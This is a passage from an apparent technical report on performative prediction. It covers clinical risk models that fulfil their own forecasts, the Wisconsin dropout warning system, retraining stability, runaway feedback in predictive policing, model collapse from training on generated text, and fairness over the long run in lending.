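The proofs assume that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that treatment now depends on one yes-or-no feature, such as fast tumour growth, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors now treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The model is then certain to be self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. It is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits or gives treatment to a group that is hurt by it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model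 was before release.

Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so an analyst can work out from the change in AUC whether that group did better or worse:

| Whom doctors treat after release | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
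| Patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The top row shows the radiotherapy example and the bottom row shows the heart attack example. The same change in AUC can mean harm or benefit, so an analyst who doesn't know the old treatment policy can't interpret it.

In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful, self-fulfilling models even when treatment effects were moderate and the treatment helped on average. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The experiments used no patient data, so they don't show how common such models are in hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging past releases. For a new model, they prefer a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers'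 patients.

### What unchanged calibration implies

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted rates match the observed ones, so that 40 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 40 per cent have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after release only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the outcome. A model that stays calibrated is useless for deciding on treatment, although it could still help with planning.

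A hospital that requires a model to stay calibrated would therefore reject the model in the heart attack example and accept one that doctors ignored. But losing calibration isn't evidence of success. The radiotherapy model also loses it, predicting 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20 per cent survive.

The proof covers patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature. With more features, opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40 per cent risk for a group of patients, and treatment then lowers the risk to 20 per cent for half of them and raises it to 60 per cent for the other half. The average is still 40 per cent, so the model looks calibrated although it has changed every patient's risk. An analyst can reduce this problem by checking calibration separately for different kinds of patient.

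### A simulation of retraining in intensive care

The heart attack example is extreme because doctors treat every high-risk patient and the treatment works well. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated weaker responses using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. To imitate a successful treatment, they took a patient whose death the model had correctly predicted and changed the recorded outcome to survival, leaving the patient's test results the same.

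They first studied a model that predicts death and is retrained on the altered records. They set its alarm threshold to catch 90 per cent of deaths, then measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm. One retraining cut specificity by between 9 and 39 per cent, depending on the assumptions. Their 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, reports that in the Boston data, preventing only 5 per cent of the correctly predicted deaths reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. Among 1,000 survivors, this would increase false alarms from 560 to 730.

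Preventing even a few deaths lowered specificity surprisingly far. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 without any intervention and 0.48 when treatment prevented 5 per cent of predicted deaths. When treatment prevented half of them, specificity was not much lower, at 0.41.

One likely reason is that the preprint's main results also assume that doctors neglect some patients whom the model predicts will survive. To simulate this, the researchers changed 1 per cent of correctly predicted survivals to deaths. In a unit where 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model's specificity is 0.44, this adds about four deaths, nearly as many as a 5 per cent prevention rate removes. The added deaths are hard to predict because these patients appeared to be at low risk. To catch 90 per cent of all deaths, the retrained model needs a lower threshold, which causes many more false alarms.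 Vaid and colleagues state that retraining can damage a model even without neglect, so neglect can't be the whole explanation.

A model can also affect a different model built later, and the team building the second might not know that the first existed. In the Mount Sinai data, 404 of the 1,074 deaths used to train a mortality model followed an acute kidney injury. A simulation added an earlier model that warned doctors of kidney injuries. When doctors prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of the linked deaths disappeared from the training data, and the mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The published paper gives losses of 8 to 15 per cent for this scenario.

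Finally, they simulated using the two models together. They assumed that acting on one prediction changes a patient's condition enough to invalidate the other prediction. When doctors acted on 75 per cent of correct warnings, the share of mortality predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 0.49 to 0.35. Much of this loss follows from the assumption. In practice, a treatment for one condition may hardly change the risk of another, so the second prediction could still be useful.

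The size of all these losses depends on how often doctors act, how often their actions work, and how often they neglect patients the model classifies as safe. According to the published paper, hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how well its recommendations will work. The simulation is good evidence that ordinary retraining can damage a model, but it can't predict how much damage would occur at a particular hospital.

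The researchers also tested two remedies, and neither fully restored performance. The first was to leave out patients whose doctors acted on a warning, which removes many of the most informative cases. In the heart attack example, it would remove all 1,000 high-risk patients. The second was to add an input marking the patients whose doctors acted on a warning, but the retrained models relied too heavily on this input and performed worse on new patients.

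### Accurate dropout predictions in Wisconsin

A model can also stay accurate for years without clear evidence that it helps anyone. Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to predict which pupils would finish high school on time. School staff could log in to see each pupil's score and a risk label of low, moderate or high.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 pupils who received scores in eighth grade. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80.

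A high-risk label is supposed to bring a pupil extra help, which should make the label less accurate. To test this, the researchers used a regression discontinuity, comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for the label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero or substantial. Five points is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

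We can't tell from the system's accuracy whether the label helped high-risk pupils graduate. If it added 5 percentage points to their graduation rate, about 65 per cent of them would have graduated without it. Either way, they would have been much less likely to graduate than pupils labelled low risk, so the ranking would have looked good.

The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. Help from schools for pupils at risk would produce this kind of error but can't explain most of it, and poor calibration from another cause is more likely. Among White pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80 per cent, the average prediction was about 35 per cent. Help would have had to raise the rate by some 45 percentage points to account for that gap, roughly nine times the estimated effect of the label. If help had caused the error, the error should also have been larger where schools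 used the system more. Districts with more Black and Hispanic pupils used it more, yet the scores were more accurate for pupils who were not White.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual predictions at all. They built one model from information about pupils, schools and districts, and another from information about schools and districts alone. Of the 11 per cent of pupils the first model ranked most at risk, 61 per cent graduated, compared with 68 per cent for the second model, so the first was better at finding pupils who would drop out. But if extra help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping the pupils on either list would produce the same number of extra graduates.

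This conclusion depends on help working equally well for pupils on both lists. The school-based list would also miss struggling pupils in good schools. But it would let the state spend money on things that help a whole school, like smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this made school-level prediction a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation.

Better records would have helped the researchers judge the system. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. The login records show that about two thirds of districts used the system each year, but staff could download every pupil's score in a single visit, so the logs don't show which scores anyone read. Records from before 2018 were lost in software changes.

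### What to record

An operator can avoid most of these gaps by setting up its records before release:

1. Write down what the model is meant to predict, including whether the predicted risk is with or without treatment.
2. Save each output with its inputs, the time and the model version.
3. Record whether anyone saw the output, and when.
4. Record what they did next, including when they did nothing.
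5. Record outcomes in the same way for everyone, whether or not anyone acted.
6. Where it is ethical, keep a comparison group for whom the system calculates scores but shows them to nobody.

Suppose that doctors see the scores of only 800 of the 1,000 high-risk patients and treat 700 of those 800. If the treated and untreated patients are otherwise alike, there will be 140 heart attacks among the 700 treated patients and 120 among the 300 untreated, or 260 in total. An analyst who has only the predictions and outcomes will see a rate of 26 per cent instead of the predicted 40. If she also has a record of who received treatment, she can see that the rate was 40 per cent among untreated patients, as predicted, and 20 per cent among treated patients.

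Records of treatment aren't enough if doctors choose whom to treat, because they might skip patients who seem healthier than their scores suggest. Those patients would have fewer heart attacks anyway. A randomly chosen comparison group avoids this problem.

Patients in the comparison group may still receive treatment, because their doctors use other information. The group's outcomes therefore show the risk under ordinary care without the score, not the risk without any treatment. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) takes the risk under ordinary care as the target for clinical scores. It also warns that recording doctors' actions is often impractical, particularly in British healthcare settings that lack the necessary digital systems. A comparison group is especially useful there because the analyst can compare outcomes without knowing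 every action.

### Telling feedback from drift and poor coverage

A model's error can also increase because the world has changed for unrelated reasons, which engineers call *drift*, or because the training data had poor coverage. The comparison group helps to distinguish these causes:

| Cause | Typical symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift | The error grows over time, including in cases where nobody acts on the output. | Follow the error in the comparison group. It grows there too. |
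| Poor coverage | The error is there from the first day, mainly in kinds of case that were rare in the training data. | Sort cases by how many similar training records exist. The error is largest where there are few, including in the comparison group. |
| Feedback | The error appears when people start to act on the output, mainly in the cases where they act. | Compare cases with the same predicted risk. The error is in the group whose scores people saw, but not in the comparison group. |

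The causes can occur together. Suppose the model predicts a 40 per cent risk, and a year after release 36 per cent of the comparison group and 18 per cent of the other patients have heart attacks. Drift has probably lowered the risk by 4 points, and acting on the scores has halved the remaining risk.

Each problem has a different remedy. If the problem is drift, the engineer can refit the model to recent data, which is the usual advice. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that went out of use after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the data. If the problem is poor coverage, she needs more data on the missing cases. If it is feedback, she should refit the model to the comparison group or include the treatment in the model, because an ordinary refit could repeat the error in the heart attack example.

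The amount of feedback can also change as people come to trust a model more or less. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether predictions affect outcomes in a given setting, with a version for repeated monitoring.

### Whether it is ethical to withhold scores

One objection to a comparison group is that it denies some patients the benefit of the score so that others can have a better model. This objection is serious if a good trial has already shown that the score helps, but before then nobody knows which group is better off. In the radiotherapy example, the patients without scores would have done better. Patients without scores still receive ordinary care.

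Having no comparison group can also harm patients. In the heart attack example, the hospital needs to know whether the risk without the score is above the 30 per cent threshold. With 96 high-risk patients in the comparison group, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, so a true rate of 40 per cent would be about two standard errors above the threshold. If none of the 96 received treatment, about 19 more of them would have heart attacks. An ordinary refit would cause 200 more heart attacks in every 1,000 such patients. This is a strong argument for a small comparison group, but the group would still need ethical review because the patients put at risk are not the ones who benefit.

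A holdout set is a group of people who go without a model's risk score so that their data can be used to update the model. A larger holdout set leaves more people without the score but makes the updated model better for everyone else. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose choosing the size that minimises total harm, and apply their method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

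A simple version shows how this works. Let $N$ be the number of patients and $n$ the number in the comparison group. Each patient in the group has an extra risk $d$ from going without the score. Everyone else has an extra risk $g/n$ from errors in the updated model, which shrink as the group grows. The expected number of extra events is

$$dn+\frac{g}{n}(N-n),\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{gN}{d}} .$$

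With 100,000 patients, $d=0.01$ and $g=1$, the best group size is about 3,160, which leads to about 62 extra events. A group of 500 or 20,000 would lead to 204, nearly all from errors in the model in the first case and from withholding the score in the second. The best size grows with the square root of the population, so a health service with 100 times as many patients would need a group only ten times as large. The hospital must estimate $d$ and $g$ before using the formula, and it may not know $d$ until it has run a trial.

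If the same doctors treat both groups, they may apply what they learn from the scores to patients without them, so randomising whole wards or clinics is better. If a hospital can't withhold scores, it can use a regression discontinuity at the treatment threshold, as the Wisconsin study did. The standard method assumes no interference between patients, an assumption that can fail when a model keeps learning, because one patient's result may change the next patient's score. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the method to models that keep learning and tests it in simulations of a cardiovascular risk model. Like any comparison at a threshold, the adapted method can't show whether the score helps the patients at the highest risk.

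## Retraining on data the model has shaped

In the heart attack example, a single ordinary refit undid the good the model had done. Most operators refit many times because the data keep changing after release, and the model itself causes part of that change.

*Retraining* means fitting the model again to data produced while an earlier version was deployed, then deploying the result. It can be written as a repeated map. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the version in use at round $t$, $D(\theta_t)$ the distribution of data that appears while it is in use, and $\ell$ the error score. The next version is

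$$\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so $G$ returns it unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced this definition in the paper that named performative prediction. They distinguish a stable model from the one with the lowest deployment risk.

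### Stable models and best models

Their example is a biased coin, but a video platform can illustrate the same effect. Suppose viewers finish 70 per cent of good videos and 30 per cent of poor ones when the platform predicts a 50 per cent completion rate for both. The platform shows videos with higher predictions more prominently, and each 10 points of prediction above or below 50 move the true rate by 2 points in the same direction, so $\beta=0.2$. Predictions of 75 per cent for good videos and 25 per cent for poor ones are stable, because they produce those same completion rates.

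The model with the lowest deployment risk predicts 83 and 17 per cent. Its predictions are wrong, since the true rates become 77 and 23 per cent, but its squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its exaggerated predictions push viewers' behaviour closer to certainty, which makes that behaviour easier to predict. If an engineer retrained this model, its predictions would drift back to 75 and 25 per cent.

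An engineer can check that a model is stable by refitting it once to the data its deployment produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check that it has the lowest deployment risk, she would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data it would have produced.

A stable model may be much worse than the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can converge to the model with the highest deployment risk. In an invented example, a shop's profit from stocking $\theta$ units is $\theta z-\tfrac12\theta^2$, where $z$ measures demand. A fuller display attracts customers, so $z=0.8\,\theta$. The profit is therefore $0.3\,\theta^2$, and the shop should stock as much as it can. But each refit treats the latest demand as fixed and recommends stocking $\theta=z$, which is 80 per cent of the previous order. Starting from 100 units, the orders fall to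 80, 64 and about 51, and approach zero, which is the only stable point and the least profitable one.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{smoothness}}{\text{curvature}}<1 .$$

*Sensitivity* is the furthest the data distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, when the model's parameters change by one unit. *Smoothness* is the most the slope of the error score can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit. *Curvature* is the lowest rate at which that slope steepens as the parameters move away from the minimum.

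The condition comes from comparing two versions of a model that differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most the sensitivity, so the slope of the average score changes by at most the sensitivity times the smoothness. The ratio of that product to the curvature is the furthest the minimum can move. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two versions by at most this ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to at most about a thousandth of what it was.

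When a model forecasts a single number and is fitted with squared error, smoothness and curvature are equal, so the ratio is the absolute value of $\beta$. When the invented town's app showed yesterday's travel times, $\beta$ was −1.6, because each extra minute of advantage it displayed for road A cut the real advantage by 1.6 minutes. The ratio was therefore 1.6, and the swings grew because it was above 1.

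The condition is tight in that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. For example, if the score has no curvature, the best fit always lies at an extreme. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give such a case, in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. Their guarantee for finite samples requires a number of records per round that grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each record. With ten measurements, halving the permitted distance from the stable model takes about a thousand times as many records.

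They also show that when the score has curvature and changes only gradually with the data, every stable model lies close to every model with the lowest deployment risk, within a distance proportional to the sensitivity. Retraining is therefore fairly safe when feedback is weak, although the guarantee only covers distance between parameters. The shop example shows that the guarantee is of little use once feedback is strong.

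Decisions based on a threshold violate the condition. In the school district with the 50 per cent cut-off, forecasts of 49.9 and 50.1 per cent lead to graduation rates of 70 and 40 per cent. Forecasts even closer to either side of the cut-off would produce the same gap, so the sensitivity has no upper limit. If the district refits each year to the latest cohort, its forecasts alternate indefinitely between 40 and 70 per cent.

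Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common in education and medicine. They cite the Wisconsin dropout study, although its estimate could not rule out a jump of zero. The general argument is still sound, because a treatment that works and is assigned by a cut-off must produce a jump.

### Randomising over several models

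In the school district, a random choice among several forecasts can be stable even though no single forecast is. The operator draws a model at random from a fixed set, uses it, and pools the data from all the draws. The set is a *stable mixture* if no single model would have had a lower average error on the pooled data than the drawn models did, by more than a small tolerance.

Farina and Perdomo show that many ordinary learning methods find such mixtures, however predictions affect the data. A method only has to be *no-regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent is no-regret under standard conditions, and refitting to all the data collected so far is no-regret for scores such as squared error.

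The district can use the second method. If it keeps every cohort, including one from before the system existed, its forecasts run 40, 55, 50, 47.5, 52, 50, 48.6 and 51.3 per cent, approaching 50. About one cohort in three gets help. A forecast drawn at random from a long series of these is nearly stable, because the pooled graduation rate is 50 per cent and no fixed forecast would have fitted the pooled data much better. Refitting only to the latest cohort failed because it discarded the evidence from the other side of the threshold.

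Each new model takes time and money to put into service. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but change its model only a few dozen times a year, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. Their second paper therefore replaces the gradual methods with a search that cuts away part of the remaining possibilities after each deployment. For a model with $d$ parameters and a tolerance $\tau$, it needs roughly $d\log(1/\tau)$ deployments. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, which could be large, the three rates compare as follows:

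| Tolerance | Gradual method, squared error | Gradual method, other convex scores | Search method, 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 46 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 92 |

They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is small. The count grows with the number of parameters, so the search suits a scorecard with ten numbers but is impractical for a neural network with millions. The proofs also require a convex score, one with no false minima, which rules out most neural networks.

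If the ratio in the earlier condition is at most 1, the operator doesn't need to keep randomising. Farina and Perdomo show that averaging the parameters of the models their search returns gives a single stable model to deploy. They also cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, when the ratio is above 1, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

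The guarantee compares the deployed models with alternatives only on data that the deployed models produced, and an alternative would have produced different data. A stable mixture may therefore have a high deployment risk and be bad for the people it concerns. In the district, helping every cohort would raise the graduation rate to 70 per cent, while the stable mixture leaves it at 50. Two identical students may also get different treatment because they started school in different years.

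Errors that fall over several rounds of retraining don't necessarily show that the model is improving either. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies systems whose users adopt the predictions, as when sellers price their houses at the predicted value. The predictions then return as data. Under certain conditions the errors shrink towards zero, and the model looks increasingly accurate because people copy it. Under other conditions the errors spread without limit.

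### Strong feedback and the stable signal

On a large platform, the model's influence on outcomes may outweigh everything else. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what retraining does in that case. It assumes that if the platform deploys a prediction $f$, the average outcome is $s+\beta f$. The *stable signal* $s$ is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video when the outcome is the time people spend watching it.

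The engineer minimises squared error plus a penalty $\delta f^2$ on large predictions. For each video, the best prediction is the average outcome divided by $1+\delta$, so the next version is

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, and retraining converges when this lies between −1 and 1. With $s=1$ and a start at 0, three cases give:

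| Round | $\beta=0.5$, no penalty | $\beta=1.5$, no penalty | $\beta=1.5$, $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.156 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 2 |

A penalty usually keeps a model from fitting noise in a small sample. When a model is retrained on data it has shaped, the penalty weakens the feedback loop, and a large enough penalty can control feedback of any strength.

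The predictions are wrong, however. In the last column the model settles on a prediction of 2, but the average outcome is then $1+1.5\times2=4$. The ranking is still correct, because a video with $s=2$ would settle at a prediction of 4 and rank higher. A platform that only needs to order its videos can therefore use the predictions as they are, but a bank that needs the actual probability of default would have to correct such predictions first.

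Without a penalty, the case $\beta=1.5$ does have a stable point, at $s/(1-\beta)=-2$. A prediction of −2 produces an average outcome of $1-3=-2$, so it is perfectly accurate, but it has the wrong sign. A video with $s=2$ would have its stable point at −4, so better videos would get lower predictions, and the platform would rank them low enough to make those predictions come true. Watch time can't be negative, but a score measured from an average could behave like this. Retraining would not stay at this point for long, since any small deviation from it grows by half in each round.

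For systems that only rank, Hardt offers an alternative to the penalty. After each refit, the engineer rescales the whole set of predictions to a fixed size, which keeps their proportions. If feedback is positive, however strong, the predictions turn towards the stable signal. In his example, clicks are 90 per cent due to a platform's ranking and 10 per cent due to quality, and he concludes that retraining will eventually settle on quality. His bound implies that predictions starting at 90 degrees to quality, and so unrelated to it, come within 10 degrees of it after at most 24 rounds.

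This encouraging result depends on two conditions that real platforms may not meet. First, the outcome must respond in a suitably regular way to the prediction, which may fail when a platform applies a threshold, such as showing only its top ten videos. Second, every kind of item must keep appearing in the data, because a video that nobody sees provides no evidence of its quality.

### How two updates reveal β

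Passive data cannot reveal $\beta$, but successive deployments supply some of the variation that passive data lack. In Hardt's model, subtracting one update from the next removes $s$, so

$$\beta=(1+\delta)\,\frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t}.$$

The first two changes in the third column of the table are 0.5 and 0.375. Their ratio is 0.75, and multiplying by 2 gives $\beta=1.5$. The first update then gives $s=2\times0.5=1$. The engineer needs no separate experiment, and the method works even if retraining would diverge. If $\beta$ differs between kinds of item, she can do the calculation separately for each kind.

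The calculation assumes that $s$ and $\beta$ are constant over both rounds. Suppose there is no feedback, but a school holiday raises $s$ from 1 to 1.2 between the first and second refits. If the initial prediction is 0, the next two are 1 and 1.2, and the engineer would conclude that $\beta=0.2$. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when conditions change over time.

The two-update estimate also assumes unlimited data. If random error gives each refitted prediction a standard error of 0.05 and the first change is 1, the standard error of $\beta$ is about 0.07. Once the model has nearly converged and moves by only 0.05 per round, the random error is as large as the change being measured, and the estimate becomes unreliable. The method therefore works best just after the first release. A randomised release gives stronger evidence because drift affects both groups equally,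 so the two-update estimate is more useful as a quick check using records the operator already has.

### Patrols that follow past patrols

Hardt's result depends on a stable signal in the data. Predictive policing data can lack one, because police find much crime only where they patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) consider a department that sends one officer each day to one of two areas. They assume the department aims to give each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

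They model the records as an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Even if the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols doesn't settle at one half. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, the long-run share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100 per cent, depending on chance early in the process. The share stays near the proportion in the old records if there are many balls at the start.

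In the urn model, if the crime rates of two areas differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, so the second area should get 52 per cent of patrols, but the model eventually gives it 100 per cent.

How fast this happens depends on how quickly the model discards old data. If the department kept every record and started with one ball for each area, it would need billions of records before the second area's share reached 90 per cent, ignoring chance. If it instead divided each year's patrols in proportion to the crimes found the year before, the ratio of the second area's patrols to the first's would grow by a tenth each year, and the second area's share would reach 90 per cent in about 23 years. Both shifts would be faster if the areas differed more in crime.

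A more realistic test used Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The area with the most police records had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day, and a randomly chosen area had 2.36. If patrols were divided in proportion to incidents, the first area would get 61 per cent of them. In simulations of 1,000 days, with 1 per cent of the balls disappearing each day to imitate a limited memory, the urn moved towards sending all patrols to the first area. The same happened when that area was compared with the one with the second most records, although its correct share was then only 56.7 per cent.

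Crimes that residents report are a stable signal because the reports don't depend on where the officer is. Giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight stopped the runaway feedback, but the urn still settled on the wrong share. For the two areas above, its formula gives 66 per cent instead of the correct 61.

The department can correct for this by discarding some of the crimes its patrols discover. If one area gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the department drops each crime found there with a probability of 90 per cent, and each crime found in the other area with a probability of 10 per cent. If the areas have equal crime rates, 100 discoveries would divide into 90 and 10, and the department would keep about nine from each. This has the same effect as inverse weighting and also requires a record of the probability of each patrol. It doesn't work once the system sends every patrol to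 one area, because there are no discoveries from the other.

The method changes only the inputs, so a department can apply it without knowing how the software works. Ensign and colleagues tried it on a version of PredPol, a commercial system that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected system's patrol shares varied widely from run to run. With the correction, they fluctuated around the right value, though they were still very noisy.

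These simulations assume that both discoveries and reports reflect the true crime rate. If residents of one area report fewer crimes because they distrust the police, the "stable" signal is biased, and removing the feedback would leave that bias in place. The simulated patrols also never deter crime. Deterrence would add a second feedback loop that opposes the first.

### Language models trained on generated text

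Text that language models write ends up in the data for later models. Hardt treats human text as the stable signal and generated text as the model's own influence. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of the next word in human text, and $P_t$ the distribution that the current model has learned. If a fraction $\lambda$ of each new training set comes from the current model and the rest is fresh human text, then

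$$P_{t+1}-P^*=\lambda\,(P_t-P^*).$$

With 90 per cent generated text, the model's original error halves in about seven rounds. The error still tends to zero if the human share shrinks slowly enough, for example from one half in the first round to a third, then a quarter, and so on. If the share instead goes from a quarter to a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on, the error only falls towards half its original size.

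Hardt's equation assumes unlimited data, so with generated text alone, $\lambda=1$ and the model never changes. With limited data, training on generated text can cause *model collapse*, the well-known finding that later models lose the rarer parts of human language. Hardt cites several 2024 papers on it, including one by Shumailov and colleagues. In a sample of 1,000 words, a word with a true frequency of one in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing. If the next model learns only from a sample without the word, it will never produce the word, and neither will its successors.

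The effect of retained data is easy to calculate for a single quantity, such as average sentence length. Suppose the first model estimates it from a sample of human text, and each round generates a new sample of the same size with the same spread of lengths. If every model learns only from the latest generated sample, the random errors add up, and after 100 rounds the typical error is ten times the original. If a tenth of each new sample is human text, the typical error levels off at 2.3 times the original. If the operator keeps the original human sample and adds every generated one to it, the typical error never exceeds 1.3 times the original, even with no new human text.

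So collapse is a much greater danger when generated text replaces human text than when it is added to human text. Hardt cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Bertrand and colleagues, who also found that real data can stabilise the loop.

However, keeping all the data also preserves old mistakes. If a tenth of each round's additions are human text and nothing is deleted, Hardt's formula implies that halving the remaining error takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. An operator that can tell human text from generated text should therefore keep the human text and discard old generated text, which requires recording where each document came from.

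The theory assumes that developers use generated text without filtering or checking it. If they keep only the best of it, or verify it with something reliable, such as a program that tests generated code, the new data may be better than the model's usual output, and the equation no longer applies. The theory also assumes that human language is independent of the models. People who pick up phrases from a chatbot weaken that assumption, and labeling documents as human-written or generated would not reveal this influence.

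### Whether the starting point matters in the long run

In the urn with equal crime rates, two identical areas can receive very different treatment forever because of what happened in the first few weeks. Zhou and colleagues want AI systems to rule this out. Let $y_i(j)$ be user $i$'s outcome at step $j$. They say that a system has *equal impact* if every user's long-run average,

$$\bar r_i=\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}y_i(j),$$

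exists, doesn't depend on the starting conditions, and is the same for everyone. The first two requirements follow if the process is *uniquely ergodic*, which means that it has only one long-run statistical pattern.

Their condition concerns a graph with an arrow for every possible move from one state to another. If the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path leads from any state to any other, a long-run pattern exists. If it is also *primitive*, meaning that every state can be reached from every state in the same fixed number of steps, the pattern is unique and the process approaches it from any start. The software's memory of the past must also fade.

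Suppose a lender judges people by their first loan, always giving credit to those who repay it and never again to those who default. The graph has no path between the two groups, so of 100 borrowers with the same 10 per cent risk, about ten lose access to credit for life through bad luck. If instead 5 per cent of approved borrowers lose access each year and 20 per cent of refused ones regain it, every borrower has credit 80 per cent of the time in the long run, whatever happened with the first loan. A path between states is not always enough to remove the effect of the starting point. The school district that alternates between 40 and 70 per cent reaches both states, but whether it helps students in a given year always depends on where it began.

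*Unique Ergodicity in the Interconnections of Ensembles with Applications to Two-Sided Markets* (2021) gives sufficient conditions for unique ergodicity in markets that match two groups, such as drivers and passengers. The conditions are that every possible response keeps at least some minimum probability and that each response brings users in different states closer together. A platform that never gives some users a second chance would violate the first condition.

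Zhou and colleagues illustrate equal impact with a simulation of mortgage lending in the United States from 2002 to 2020. Each of the five trials has 1,000 households, with races and incomes drawn from census figures. A household that gets a mortgage borrows 3.5 times its income at 2.16 per cent interest and spends 10,000 dollars on basic living costs. The more of its income it has left, the more likely it is to repay. By their formula, a household earning 15,000 dollars repays about 90 per cent of the time, and one earning 50,000 almost always does.

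In Zhou and colleagues' lending example, everyone gets a mortgage in the first two years. After that, the lender refits a scorecard every year using each household's past default rate and whether its income exceeds $15,000. They report that default rates fall towards a similar level across the three racial groups and across individual households.

The simulation is weaker evidence for equal impact than it appears. It draws a new income for every household each year, so nobody stays poor, and much of the convergence between households of the same race follows from that assumption. Default rates can also fall because the lender stops lending, so they can be equal among borrowers even when access to credit is very unequal. The example scorecard subtracts 8.17 points times the past default rate and adds 5.77 points for an income above $15,000. A household below that income scores at most zero,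 under the cut-off of 0.4, so it gets no mortgage and cannot default on one.

Many controllers use *integral action*, which means they add up past errors and keep adjusting until the error is zero. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (2018) shows that integral action can also make a system lose ergodicity, even when the users behave harmlessly and the controller meets its target.

*On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (2017) gives an example in which four users share a resource. Two tend to use it when the control signal is high, and the other two when it is low. Suppose the target is two users at a time. If the signal starts high, the first pair uses the resource and the total meets the target, so the controller tends to leave the signal high. If it starts low, the same happens with the second pair. The operator sees the same total in both cases, but each user's share depends on the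 controller's initial internal state.

A lender that keeps moving its cut-off until exactly 3 per cent of loans default also uses integral action. It could instead let the influence of old errors fade. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* proves that for certain populations and filters, stable control of this kind always gives ergodic behaviour, but the lender would then usually miss its 3 per cent target by a little. It would have to follow individual borrowers over time to find out whether it has the problem, because the problem doesn't show in the total.

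### What European law requires

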